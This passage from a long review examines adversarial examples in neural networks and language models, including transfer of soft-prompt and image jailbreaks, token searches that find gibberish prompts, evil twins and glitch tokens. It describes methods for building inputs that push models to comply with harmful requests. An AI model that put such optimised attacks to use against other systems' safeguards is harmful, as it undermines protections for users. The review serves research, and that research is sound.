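When H is 4,096, as in Llama 3 8B, this is √(2 / 12,868), or about 0.012. An internal change that raises the first network's output by 1 would typically move the second network's output by about 0.012, up or down. The average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√H, but large effects become rare much faster as H grows. Gupta and colleagues' bound puts the chance of transferring even a tenth of the effect below 3 in a billion.

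The proof depends on the networks computing exactly the same function. Separately trained networks usually agree on ordinary photographs but may disagree on ones that an attacker has altered. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. The proof explains why internal attacks can fail to transfer even between networks that behave identically, but it does not show how well input attacks transfer in practice.

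### Tests on classifiers and language models

To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign 20 pictures from one class to another chosen class. When they added the perturbation to the pictures, it worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they hadn't used to build it. When they instead added a perturbation to the numbers inside a network, it worked on that network but rarely on others. The main exception was the first layer, where perturbations occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' internal numbers hadn't yet diverged much. Making the internal perturbations larger increased their effect on the original network but didn't make them transfer any better, and neither did building them against as many as seven networks at once.

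The smallest limit was 0.25, which is eight times the standard limit for these pictures if it is on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Perturbations that large might transfer because they add something recognisable to the picture, so this test is better evidence about internal attacks than about faint changes to the input.

For language models, the team used "soft prompts", lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of tokens, to try to get models to comply with harmful requests. A soft prompt built for one model only makes sense in another that uses lists of the same length, so the team compared eight models in three groups. Soft prompts that worked on one model mostly had no effect on the others in its group. Their success on the original model also varied a lot between attempts, which limits the conclusions. Attacks made of real tokens, however, have transferred between language models.

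Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama model with about 3 billion weights, which the team had trained a little further on different data. The internal numbers of these versions pointed in almost the same directions, with cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. Some pairs of those unrelated models still scored as high as 0.99 on a second measure, which compares how each model arranges a set of texts relative to one another and isn't affected by rotation. Two rotated copies of the same model would also have a high score on this measure and a cosine near zero, so the simplified model may be close to the truth for some pairs. However, the 13 versions had nearly the same weights and so were alike in every other way too, which means the experiment can't show that aligned internals alone caused the transfer.

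### Pictures given to language models

In 2024, two teams, one led by Schaeffer and the other by Rando, built pictures that made vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, comply with requests they should refuse. The pictures worked on the models they were built for but on almost no others, even when one team used eight models at once to build them. Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why the pictures transferred so poorly.

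Many of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a projector translates them into the kind of numbers a language model uses for tokens, and the language model writes the answer. Each model's projector learns its own translation. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is therefore the real input the models share, while a picture acts more like a change to their internal numbers.

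Three results support this. First, the team built strings of text to attack two vision-language models at a time, then tested the strings, without pictures, on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on models that contained the same language model as the models attacked. Second, no two models had similar internal numbers for the same pictures just after the projector. Third, when the team skipped the projector and searched directly for numbers to feed into the language model, the attacks transferred.

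The explanation stretches the original distinction, though. All of these models take pixels as input, so by the proof, an altered picture would transfer perfectly between models that computed the same function of pixels and text. The failures imply that the models respond differently to altered pictures, even if they agree on ordinary ones. Different projectors could cause that, but other parts may contribute. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that different image encoders rely on different regions of the same picture, and that the language model may use still others when it answers. The models Rando's team studied are also a different type, which combines pictures and text from the start. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these too represent pictures in different ways, but they didn't test them.

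Some attacks on pictures do transfer between models that handle both pictures and text. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) improved such transfer between models that match pictures with captions. McDonald and colleagues also fooled a large model with pictures altered to fool other models. In both cases the attacker only needed the model to misread a picture, whereas Schaeffer's team wanted one picture that would make a model comply with any harmful request, a much harder goal. That difficulty may explain part of the failure, as with the speech systems. Gupta and colleagues say it is still unclear which differences between the successful and unsuccessful attacks matter most.

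## Language models given unreadable prompts

Pictures built to control one language model rarely work on another, but strings of text often do, including strings that look like gibberish. Before treating such a string as an adversarial example, researchers need to check whether it still contains words the model can use and whether people can read it.

### Searching one token at a time

To find an unreadable prompt, a researcher first picks a harmless target text, such as the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article. The probability that the model writes the target after a given prompt is the product of the probabilities it gives to each of the target's tokens in turn. The researcher then swaps tokens in the prompt one at a time and keeps the swaps that make the target more probable. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) started from 20 exclamation marks and ran 1,000 steps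 of greedy coordinate gradient, the most common method.

If the model has 32,000 tokens to choose from, a 20-token prompt has about 640,000 neighbours that differ from it by one token, so researchers need the gradient to shortlist swaps. The gradient is less reliable for tokens than for pixels because it predicts the effect of a tiny change to the numbers that represent a token, while a swap replaces all those numbers at once. Researchers therefore still have to run the model on the shortlisted swaps.

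Text also differs from images in that people can see any altered word or character, as Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. Researchers therefore have to judge whether the meaning has changed, rather than just cap the size of the change as they do with pixels. The exception is splitting the same text into different tokens, which Steger and colleagues studied. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained models to respond consistently however a prompt was split. The models became harder to attack in this way but lost some accuracy on standard tests, a loss that Steger and colleagues had not found.

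### Evil twins

The soil prompt came from a search that matched many replies at once. Melamed and colleagues took a readable prompt, collected 100 replies to it from Vicuna-7B, a small open assistant, and searched for another string that made those replies as probable as possible. They called the result an evil twin. To measure how closely it matched the original, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

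average of [ log P(reply | original prompt) − log P(reply | new prompt) ]

The average is over replies to the original prompt. It is zero only if both prompts give every possible reply the same probability.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the same 100 replies, was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical reply was therefore about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These ratios build up over a whole reply. For a 100-token reply, they correspond to each token being about 4% and 15% less probable, respectively.

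The divergence tests whether two prompts lead to the same wording, which is stricter than testing whether they lead to the same information. GPT-4's question would also get a good account of how stars form, perhaps with a different opening. The search had an advantage too, because it directly optimised the match to the replies, while GPT-4 only guessed.

Much of the search's success depended on the readable words it started from. Across 100 prompts, it beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. With a penalty for unnatural text, the search still beat GPT-4 81% of the time, though it usually did worse than without the penalty.

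Melamed and colleagues then gave the 100 garbled prompts found on Vicuna to other models from 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4 rated how well each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 prompts, Vicuna-7B itself on 71, GPT-4 on 62, Claude 3 Sonnet on 54 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. If the prompts worked mainly by exploiting quirks in Vicuna's weights, they should have worked best on Vicuna. It seems more likely that a capable model can infer the request from fragments such as "of stars". However, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that a small part of a model's internal activity is enough to tell garbled prompts from readable ones.

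### Garbled facts and sums

Duan and colleagues tested whether models could use the information in garbled text. They searched for strings that two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, would translate back into a given sentence. Each search started with the words of that sentence, shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks. One sentence described how many starfish a girl named Carly had collected and how many arms they had. Its garbled version kept "Carly", "starfish", "arms" and all the numbers, among fragments such as "algebra dinner!"

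The team garbled 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and the facts from 100 easy arithmetic problems. The questions stayed readable. These are the average scores of five models that the search had not used, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o:

| Version of the facts | Questions about invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
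| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Garbled by search | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with added marks | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The search starts from the shuffled text, so the difference between the last two rows is what the search added. It doubled the score on arithmetic. Stronger models benefited most, as with the evil twins. Llama-3-70B solved 75% of the garbled problems, while the two models used in the search averaged 31%.

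Duan and colleagues conclude that the strings contain "features", Ilyas and colleagues' term for patterns in photographs. But in the next-class experiment on photographs, everything people could see suggested the wrong answer, while the garbled strings still contain readable words that suggest the right one. When Duan and colleagues started without the original words and barred the search from using them, the results were much worse.

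The search does more than preserve keywords, since the shuffled version has all the keywords and scores lower. The team also tried keeping only the 70% of tokens that most influenced a model. Accuracy on arithmetic was then 12% to 25%, compared with 41% to 75% for the garbled versions. The shuffled text is a fairer comparison, because keeping only some tokens can delete information the problem needs, such as the number 14 in the starfish example. The search may have improved on the shuffled text by adding tokens that link each number to the right object.

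### Learning from garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also trained models on garbled text. They took 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, garbled only the instructions, and trained three base models on the result. In 49.7% of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred these models' replies to those of models trained on the readable instructions, so the two kinds of training seem about equally good.

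But a model can learn how an assistant should reply from the answers alone. To find out how much the instructions contributed, the team also trained models with random tokens in place of the instructions, or with no instructions at all. The table gives their scores on a mixed set of standard tests:

| Instructions in the training data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
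| Garbled | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

The two smaller models did nearly as well with no instructions, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they learned from the garbled ones. Llama-3-70B clearly did learn from them, scoring almost 12 points higher than with no instructions. The search started from the original words, so this may show only that a large model can learn from damaged sentences.

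Another result suggests that garbled strings have something in common. Models trained on garbled arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on readable problems and 11.9% for models trained with random tokens. The models trained on garbled problems may have learned a hidden code that the strings share, but they could also have become better at ignoring irrelevant tokens, which would help with any new garbled problem.

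### Text that current models can read and people can't

Duan and colleagues' main tests compared models with each other, so they don't show how much of the garbled text people could have understood. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) included people in their tests in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They generated text by asking models to compress long passages without keeping them readable, rather than by searching for tokens. The models responded with a mixture of abbreviations, symbols, emojis and words from several languages.

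The team gave ten of these texts, with three multiple-choice questions each, to university students and to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The students answered fewer questions correctly than they did with the original texts, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. The compressed texts were also very unlike ordinary writing. Zhu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between at each step. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, perplexity rose from 7.7 on the originals to 109 on the compressed versions.

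Models could usually read texts that other models had compressed. On 214 questions, Gemini answered 97.2% correctly from the original texts, 93.5% from texts compressed by GPT-5.4, and 77.1% from texts compressed by Kimi. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 compressed texts the least, which may be why its versions were easier to use.

These texts have meaning, and a person who knew every language and abbreviation in them could presumably work out most of it. They are hard for people to read because few people know as many writing systems as a language model, which learns them from text. The models wrote these texts to be informative, so the study doesn't show how current models respond to gibberish found by a token search.

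### Forcing an exact reply

Cherepanova and Zou set a much harder task, in which each prompt had to make a model produce a particular sentence word for word. The harmless targets were 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia, 200 news headlines and 200 first sentences from corporate emails. The search found working prompts for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences with Vicuna-7B and 40% with LLaMA2-7B, an assistant from Meta. For the emails, the rates were 35% and 20%.

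The search worked best on short targets. It succeeded for 91% of targets with up to 10 tokens on Vicuna and 71% on LLaMA2, but for targets longer than 22 tokens it succeeded less than 20% and 10% of the time, respectively. Longer prompts also helped, with an increase from 20 to 30 tokens raising the success rate for Wikipedia sentences on LLaMA2 from 40% to 67%. The kinds of text that were more predictable to the models also tended to be easier to produce. The search succeeded for less than 3% of targets made of random tokens.

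Counting explains part of the difficulty with random targets. In this test, a model produced only one reply to each prompt, and there are exactly as many 20-token prompts as 20-token targets. If most prompts lead to ordinary replies, then most random targets can't have a prompt that produces them. This would apply to any system that turns strings into strings. An attacker who wants an image classifier to output the label "gibbon" has an easier job, because the classifier has only a few possible labels.

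On LLaMA2, successful gibberish worked better than a plain request. The model gave each of the Wikipedia sentence's tokens a typical probability of about 55% after gibberish, compared with about 15% after "Repeat this sentence:" and the sentence. A chat model may start with a polite phrase before repeating the sentence, which would lower the 15% figure. On Vicuna, the plain request worked better, with a probability of 91%, compared with 77% for gibberish.

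These prompts resemble adversarial images more than the evil twins do. Only about 2 of their 20 tokens also appeared in the target, and removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of them. A reader who had understood a request from fragments could usually still understand it with one missing. Even so, many of the failures stayed on topic. One string meant to produce a sentence about a Russian pop group's second album instead made Vicuna describe an album by a different Russian band.

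### Why the search returns gibberish

The search has no reason to prefer readable text. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(prompt | answer) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt)

The usual search maximises only the first term on the right. The second term is how likely the prompt is as text. Suppose a readable question gives the answer a probability of 50% and a garbled string gives it 90%, but the question is 10^20 times as likely as text. The usual search picks the garbled string, although the full formula gives the question a far higher score.

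The team tested this on a version of Llama with about a billion weights, using 371 answers to factual questions. Their method starts from a question written by a second model, which they had trained to generate questions from answers. It then makes random edits to the prompt and accepts or rejects each one according to the full formula. Its prompts were readable and only slightly less effective than the real questions. The usual search found prompts that were more effective than the real questions but looked like nonsense. Adding the second term to that search still produced nonsense when it started from random tokens, so how the search moves through possible prompts also matters.

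A search tends to find gibberish even when readable prompts would work almost as well, because there are far more gibberish strings to find. Their number doesn't explain why a model gives the right answer after some of them.

### Instructions that have nothing to do with the task

A prompt can also be readable but irrelevant to the task. In *Spurious Prompts* (May 2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues searched for instructions that improved a model's test scores without mentioning the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates on topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that used words related to the task. The team kept the five best, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. The final prompts were about as dissimilar to the task descriptions as random text was.

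They also tried prompts made mostly of meaningless characters, with just enough English to specify the format of the answer. These are the results on a set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Best standard prompt | Irrelevant prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

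Batorski and colleagues conclude that gibberish prompts can do as well as readable irrelevant ones, or better. But their gibberish comparison gives the best standard scores for Llama and OLMo as only 28.9% and 25.6%, while their full results include the higher scores shown in the table. Compared with those higher scores, gibberish clearly helped only the largest model.

Even there, the gibberish itself may not be the cause of the improvement. With standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved between 47% and 83% of a set of school maths problems, while the much smaller OLMo reached 90% with an irrelevant prompt. The standard prompts may have lowered Qwen's scores, for example by leading to answers that were too long or in the wrong format. If so, any prompt that avoided these problems would look effective.

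The team could also push models towards particular answers. A readable prompt made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on 99.7% of the science questions, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer and 56.7% for gibberish. But the readable prompts for this test were about coming first, so they did hint at what the team wanted.

Batorski and colleagues report that their prompts transferred poorly between models. Some of that reflects differences in the models' ability. The maths prompt found for OLMo gave Llama a score of 36.5%, but Llama's own best irrelevant prompt gave it only 38.7%. Transfer did lower the smallest Qwen model's score, from 53.2% to 37.8%. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) found more transfer with a more lenient test. It combined irrelevant cues, such as ones about animals or phrasing, to push one model's answer up or down. For most pairs of models, the second model's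 answer moved in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

### Scrambled word order

Older language models often gave the same answer after a sentence was changed so that it meant nothing to people. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model, to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. When they sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically, the model kept its answer in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%. Chance alone would produce the same answer a third of the time.

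People who tried to reconstruct damaged sentences gave the right answer 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact ones. The 35% covers nine kinds of damage, some of which removed or replaced half the words, so it isn't directly comparable with the 79%. The difference may come partly from the data. Models trained only on scrambled sentences did almost as well on normal ones, so the answer was usually predictable from the words alone. Like the non-robust features in photographs, these word patterns work on ordinary examples, and nothing in the training discouraged the model from relying on them. Training the model to recognise invalid sentences fixed much of the problem without reducing its accuracy.

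Newer models can also cope with scrambled text when order doesn't matter much. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had models write out their reasoning on competition maths problems, shuffled all the words, and made the models answer immediately from the shuffled text. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 77.7%, compared with 78.0% from the intact reasoning, and its base model did equally well. DeepSeek-V3.1's score did not fall, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 91.3% to 62.2%. When random words replaced the reasoning, no model scored above 3.3%.

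This kind of reading is easy because the answer usually appears somewhere in the reasoning and the model only has to pick it out. Shuffling the words reduced OLMo's accuracy from 55.9% to 0.25% when the task was to write a program, where order is essential. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found a similar limit with scrambled fixed expressions. Models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the original order, which people can often do.

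Scrambling a sentence does change how models represent it. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how pairs of models represent the same sentences internally. Their agreement was 0.47 when both were given the intact sentence, 0.44 when one was given a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one was given the same words scrambled. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, so the early stages seem to respond mainly to which words are present. A model can therefore give the same answer to a scrambled sentence even though much of its internal processing has changed.

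### Sentences that models rate too highly

Language models can also score nonsense as if it were normal writing. Golan and colleagues took natural eight-word sentences and replaced words so that one model assigned the sentence a much lower probability while another assigned it a probability at least as high as before. They tested nine models, all from 2020 or earlier, and asked 100 native English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter.

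GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" about 40 billion times as likely as "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence. For all nine models, people usually preferred a natural sentence to an altered version of it, even when the model rated the altered version at least as highly.

Two of the nine models were tables of how often pairs or triples of words occur together, not neural networks, and they matched people's choices worst. One of them scored "One versed in circumference of highschool I rambled" higher than a normal sentence, because each pair of neighbouring words is plausible enough. So a system that learns from text can overrate nonsense without being a neural network. GPT-2, which matched people's choices best, still made the same kind of mistake.

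The people in this experiment judged how likely a sentence was, which is different from judging whether it means anything. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) found that people could see a possible meaning in many sentences that earlier researchers had labelled nonsensical. When two language models generated situations in which such sentences might be used, people found the sentences more sensible about three-quarters of the time.

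## Unreadable prompts taken apart

Only a few of the tokens in a garbled prompt may be responsible for its effect. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) looked for these tokens in *Evil twins are not that evil* by deleting and replacing tokens one at a time and checking whether the output changed. They tested six open models, mainly Pythia-6.9B, a base model with 6.9 billion weights.

The researchers gave Pythia passages from Wikipedia that broke off mid-sentence and recorded how it continued each one. Then they searched for a ten-token prompt that made Pythia write exactly the same continuation, which was about eight tokens long on average. They discarded every search that hadn't succeeded after 50 steps, so the 208 prompts they studied probably over-represent outputs that are easy to produce.

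### Deleting and replacing tokens

The team deleted each token in turn, kept any shorter prompt that still produced the same output, and repeated the process until no token could be deleted without changing the output. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The search had to fill ten positions even when fewer would do, so some tokens were probably padding. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and the like made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained.

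Rakotonirina and colleagues tested every token and found that the prompts could do without only about a fifth of them. Deleting a token at random would therefore have broken most of these prompts, just as losing one token usually broke Cherepanova and Zou's, so the two results are consistent even though they seem to conflict.

The last token could almost never be removed. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the garbled prompts never occur in the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on. But the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the output's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary writing. Pythia was trained to predict the next token, so it makes sense that a prompt has to end with a token that leads naturally into the output.

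Next, the team replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile, one at a time. Most replacements changed the output, but 76.4% of the tokens had at least one working substitute, meaning one that left the output unchanged. The average token had 303 working substitutes, or 3% of those tried, and half had 15 or fewer. The team calls tokens with few working substitutes keywords and tokens with many fillers. A keyword's working substitutes tend to be related to it in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". A filler's can be unrelated numbers, surnames or parts of words, but deleting the filler changes the output.

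After the deletions, one prompt read "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", and Pythia continued "to sell it to pay off her debts." Replacing "Anne" with "Im" changed the ending to "to sell it to a wealthy collector." Replacing "creditors" with a pair of brackets removed the sale and the debts, and the ending became "to take a break from her work and go for a walk." So "creditors" seems to supply the topic, while "decides" leads to a continuation that starts with "to". Someone who saw only the prompt might well guess that the story was about selling a painting to pay a debt.

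Other prompts are harder to explain. One ended with an opening quotation mark and made Pythia write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." It contained the word "critics", which fits a quoted review. About half of the prompt could be removed, including "proper" and "184", but "pulls" and "embry" were needed, for no reason that a person can see.

The four researchers also labelled tokens as important or unimportant by eye. The tokens they called important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 35 for the rest. On a shared sample, all four agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected if each had tossed a coin. But they had designed the study, and they saw the output next to the prompt, which makes it easy to pick out a token like "creditors" when the output is about debts. The exercise shows that people can partly explain these prompts after seeing the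 output, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reader could predict the output from the prompt.

### The same tests on ordinary sentences

Rakotonirina and colleagues then ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. They also shuffled the tokens that remained in both kinds of prompt. They scored each new output from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of words it shared with the old one:

| | Garbled prompts | Wikipedia passages |
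|---|---|---|
| Average length before deletion | 10 tokens | 39 tokens |
| Prompts that could lose at least one token | 73.2% | Over 99.5% |
| Score after shuffling all tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Score after shuffling all but the last token | 0.06 | 0.03 |

On average, the team could delete 61% of a Wikipedia passage without changing what Pythia wrote next. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and Pythia continued "of which would come from the Treasury." It wrote the same words after the team deleted "the Government for", which left a phrase that makes little sense. Like the garbled prompts, the passages had keywords and fillers, but their last token mattered even more.

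The team concludes that garbled prompts work because of how language models process text in general. Pythia seems to rely heavily on the last token and on words related to the topic, and often doesn't need a grammatical sentence. If so, the strings found by the search contain the cues Pythia would also use in a normal sentence, rather than a secret code, but lack the words that would make them readable to people.

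The order of the cues matters, though. Shuffling the earlier tokens ruined the output, although the team had expected their order to matter little. Some neighbouring tokens may belong together, such as the parts of a split word. When a pair of tokens in a garbled prompt also occurred in the Pile in either order, the prompt's order was the more common one 60.5% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Cherepanova and Zou also found a little structure in their prompts, whose tokens were easier to predict from one another than those in random strings but harder than those in natural text.

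Melamed and colleagues found similar patterns in 17 small models. In both garbled and readable prompts, one token usually had far more influence than the rest, and in base models it was often a punctuation mark. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that the search couldn't produce word fragments. For the sentence "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed", the search found a string that included "Timothy", "display", "colours", "page" and "beamed", and ended with an exclamation mark. Removing the exclamation mark changed the model's behaviour more than five times as much as removing any other token. The string makes no sense as a sentence, but its words are clearly related to Bob and his picture.

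The comparison between garbled prompts and Wikipedia passages is imperfect because the passages were about four times as long and so had more tokens that could be deleted, although 95% of them also lost tokens from among the last ten. The test also missed some effects of deletion. Pythia always output the most probable token, so a deletion could make an output much less probable without changing it.

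The results were similar in four other base models, where 60% to 86% of the garbled prompts could lose a token. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, only 27% could. Its prompts seem to contain less padding, but the study doesn't explain why.

### Different activity inside the network

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), an earlier study by three of the four researchers behind the later one, found large differences in how models process readable and unreadable prompts. It tested two base models from Meta, with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, on completing facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. A readable prompt was the place's name followed by "belongs to the continent of". The larger model did better with a prompt found by a search, which was the name followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough".

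Across all the tasks, the larger model gave the right answer 46.1% of the time with garbled prompts and 28.8% with readable ones. The higher accuracy isn't very surprising, because the search used up to 1,000 example facts for each task, while people wrote the readable prompts without fitting them to the model. Soft prompts, which are made of numbers that don't correspond to tokens, reached 58.0%.

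To compare the processing, the team looked at units inside each layer that are thought to store knowledge. A unit becomes active when the numbers passing through the layer match a pattern it has learned. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. Two readable prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, but this relationship almost disappeared when one prompt was readable and the other was garbled.

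The team then looked for words that strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. For readable prompts, these were mostly ordinary words, including verbs, while for garbled prompts in the smaller model, many were programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". The team suggests that the models had accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. But this part of the evidence is weak, because only four units in each model met the criteria for being typical of garbled prompts. In the larger model, more of the associated words were ordinary ones, and readable and garbled prompts also overlapped more. The difference between the two kinds of prompt may therefore shrink as models grow, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

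Kervadec and colleagues also ran the search on untrained copies of the larger model, and the garbled prompts it found retrieved almost no facts. An untrained network has no facts to retrieve, so this result doesn't show whether learning from text creates the sensitivity to gibberish or only supplies the facts that gibberish can retrieve.

Both studies can be right. Rakotonirina and colleagues changed the prompt and looked at the output, while Kervadec and colleagues measured activity inside the model. A model could combine cues in much the same way for both kinds of prompt but activate different units because the cues differ. For example, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" has no verb or preposition, so units that respond to those would stay inactive. The tasks also differed, since one set of prompts had to produce a single sentence and the other had to work for hundreds of different places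 or people.

Melamed and colleagues' results support this reading. They estimated what each model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. In models trained as assistants, the predictions for a garbled prompt and its readable counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again at the end. The final similarity was guaranteed because the search selected prompts that gave matching outputs. The differences in the middle layers fit what Kervadec and colleagues found.

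Melamed and colleagues also switched off the parts of each layer that best distinguished garbled prompts from readable ones. In most layers, this affected both kinds about equally. One might expect a larger effect on garbled prompts if they depended on a separate pathway. The two kinds produce different internal activity, but there is little evidence that the model processes them in separate ways.

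### What the search contributes

These prompts look like gibberish partly because the usual search doesn't select for readability, and there are far more unreadable strings for it to find. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' replacement test, the average prompt had more than 2,000 variants that differed by one token and made the model produce exactly the same words.

The search that Nando Tezoh and colleagues published in August 2026 also favours likely text, and so finds readable prompts. An AI judge found its prompts more plausible than those from three other searches for 329 of 371 answers. But they weren't always the original questions. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was about Wimbledon singles titles, while the search found "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page".

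When the usual token search started from random tokens, it produced nonsense even with a preference for likely text. When it started from a readable question, the same preference led to much more readable prompts, such as "who won the world's defeating singles player in tennis?", but these were less effective than the real questions. Without the preference, even a search that started from a readable question produced garbled text, and "tennis" was almost the only recognisable word left in the prompt for Federer. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) also reports that starting from a readable sentence leads to more natural prompts, which still steer a model's behaviour competitively.

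The gibberish appearance of a prompt is evidence more about the search that found it than about the model. The model may not respond better to gibberish, and a readable prompt might also work. But if a garbled string makes an answer likely, that is a fact about the model, and the string still works after someone finds a readable prompt for the same answer.

The same applies to images, where a search that starts from static usually ends close to its starting point. Salvatore and colleagues guess that language models also accept enormous numbers of gibberish strings, and the results for text are consistent with this. None of this requires a cause specific to language, although learning from text seems to determine which words serve as cues.

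### Tokens that the model rarely saw

Some strange behaviour in language models has a cause that image classifiers lack. Before training a language model, developers choose its vocabulary of tokens, usually by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. If they do this on different text from what they later use for training, the vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appear in the training text. The numbers that represent such a token then stay close to their random starting values or drift in ways unrelated to its meaning.

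Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered the effects while studying how GPT models represent tokens. They noticed odd tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", which turned out to be usernames. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the first, it output "distribute". An earlier OpenAI model produced evasions or insults for some of these "glitch tokens", and repeatedly output "You are a banana." for one of them. Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused problems. They described the models as "merely confused" by 241 of these, for instance repeating "ysics" as "physics". OpenAI soon changed ChatGPT so that the original examples stopped working.

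Merging also leaves unused pieces in the vocabulary. The token " TheNitrome" is there because it was a step towards " TheNitromeFan", even though it hardly ever appears alone.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens in a wide range of open models. They used each model's weights to pick out suspicious tokens, then checked whether the model could repeat them. They found rarely trained tokens in every model, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. For one model with public training data, their signs of poor training closely tracked how often each token had appeared in that data.

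Glitch tokens probably explain little about the garbled prompts for Pythia. Its developers built the vocabulary from the same collection of text they used for training, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14 rarely trained tokens among the 993 most suspicious ones in a Pythia model of about the same size. Rakotonirina and colleagues could also replace most tokens in their prompts with a common token without changing the output, which counts against this explanation.

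Melamed and colleagues found that garbled prompts use rarer tokens than readable ones, and suggest that poorly trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal. But a search that ignores how common each token is would pick rare ones anyway, since ordinary text mostly repeats the same few common words.

Glitch tokens still affect current models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Each model failed at least one task on between 12% and 20% of its vocabulary. This is far more than Land and Bartolo found, largely because the test is much broader and can catch words that a model understands but whose letters it miscounts.

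One model read "fortawesome" as the name of a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the name had a space in the middle. Tang and colleagues fixed such errors by feeding the model the same letters as several ordinary tokens, testing different splits to find the best one for each glitch token. This repaired 85% of them on average without retraining the models, while undoing only the tokenizer's last merge repaired about 40%. In most cases, the models could handle the string of letters and failed only because of the token that stood for it.

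A glitch token is nearly the opposite of an unreadable prompt. A person can easily read and copy "SolidGoldMagikarp", but the model can't. Its effect is also usually erratic, whereas an unreadable prompt reliably produces a chosen output. Neural networks that don't process language also behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. Glitch tokens are a special case of this problem that comes from splitting text into a fixed vocabulary.

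### Made-up words that produce pictures of birds

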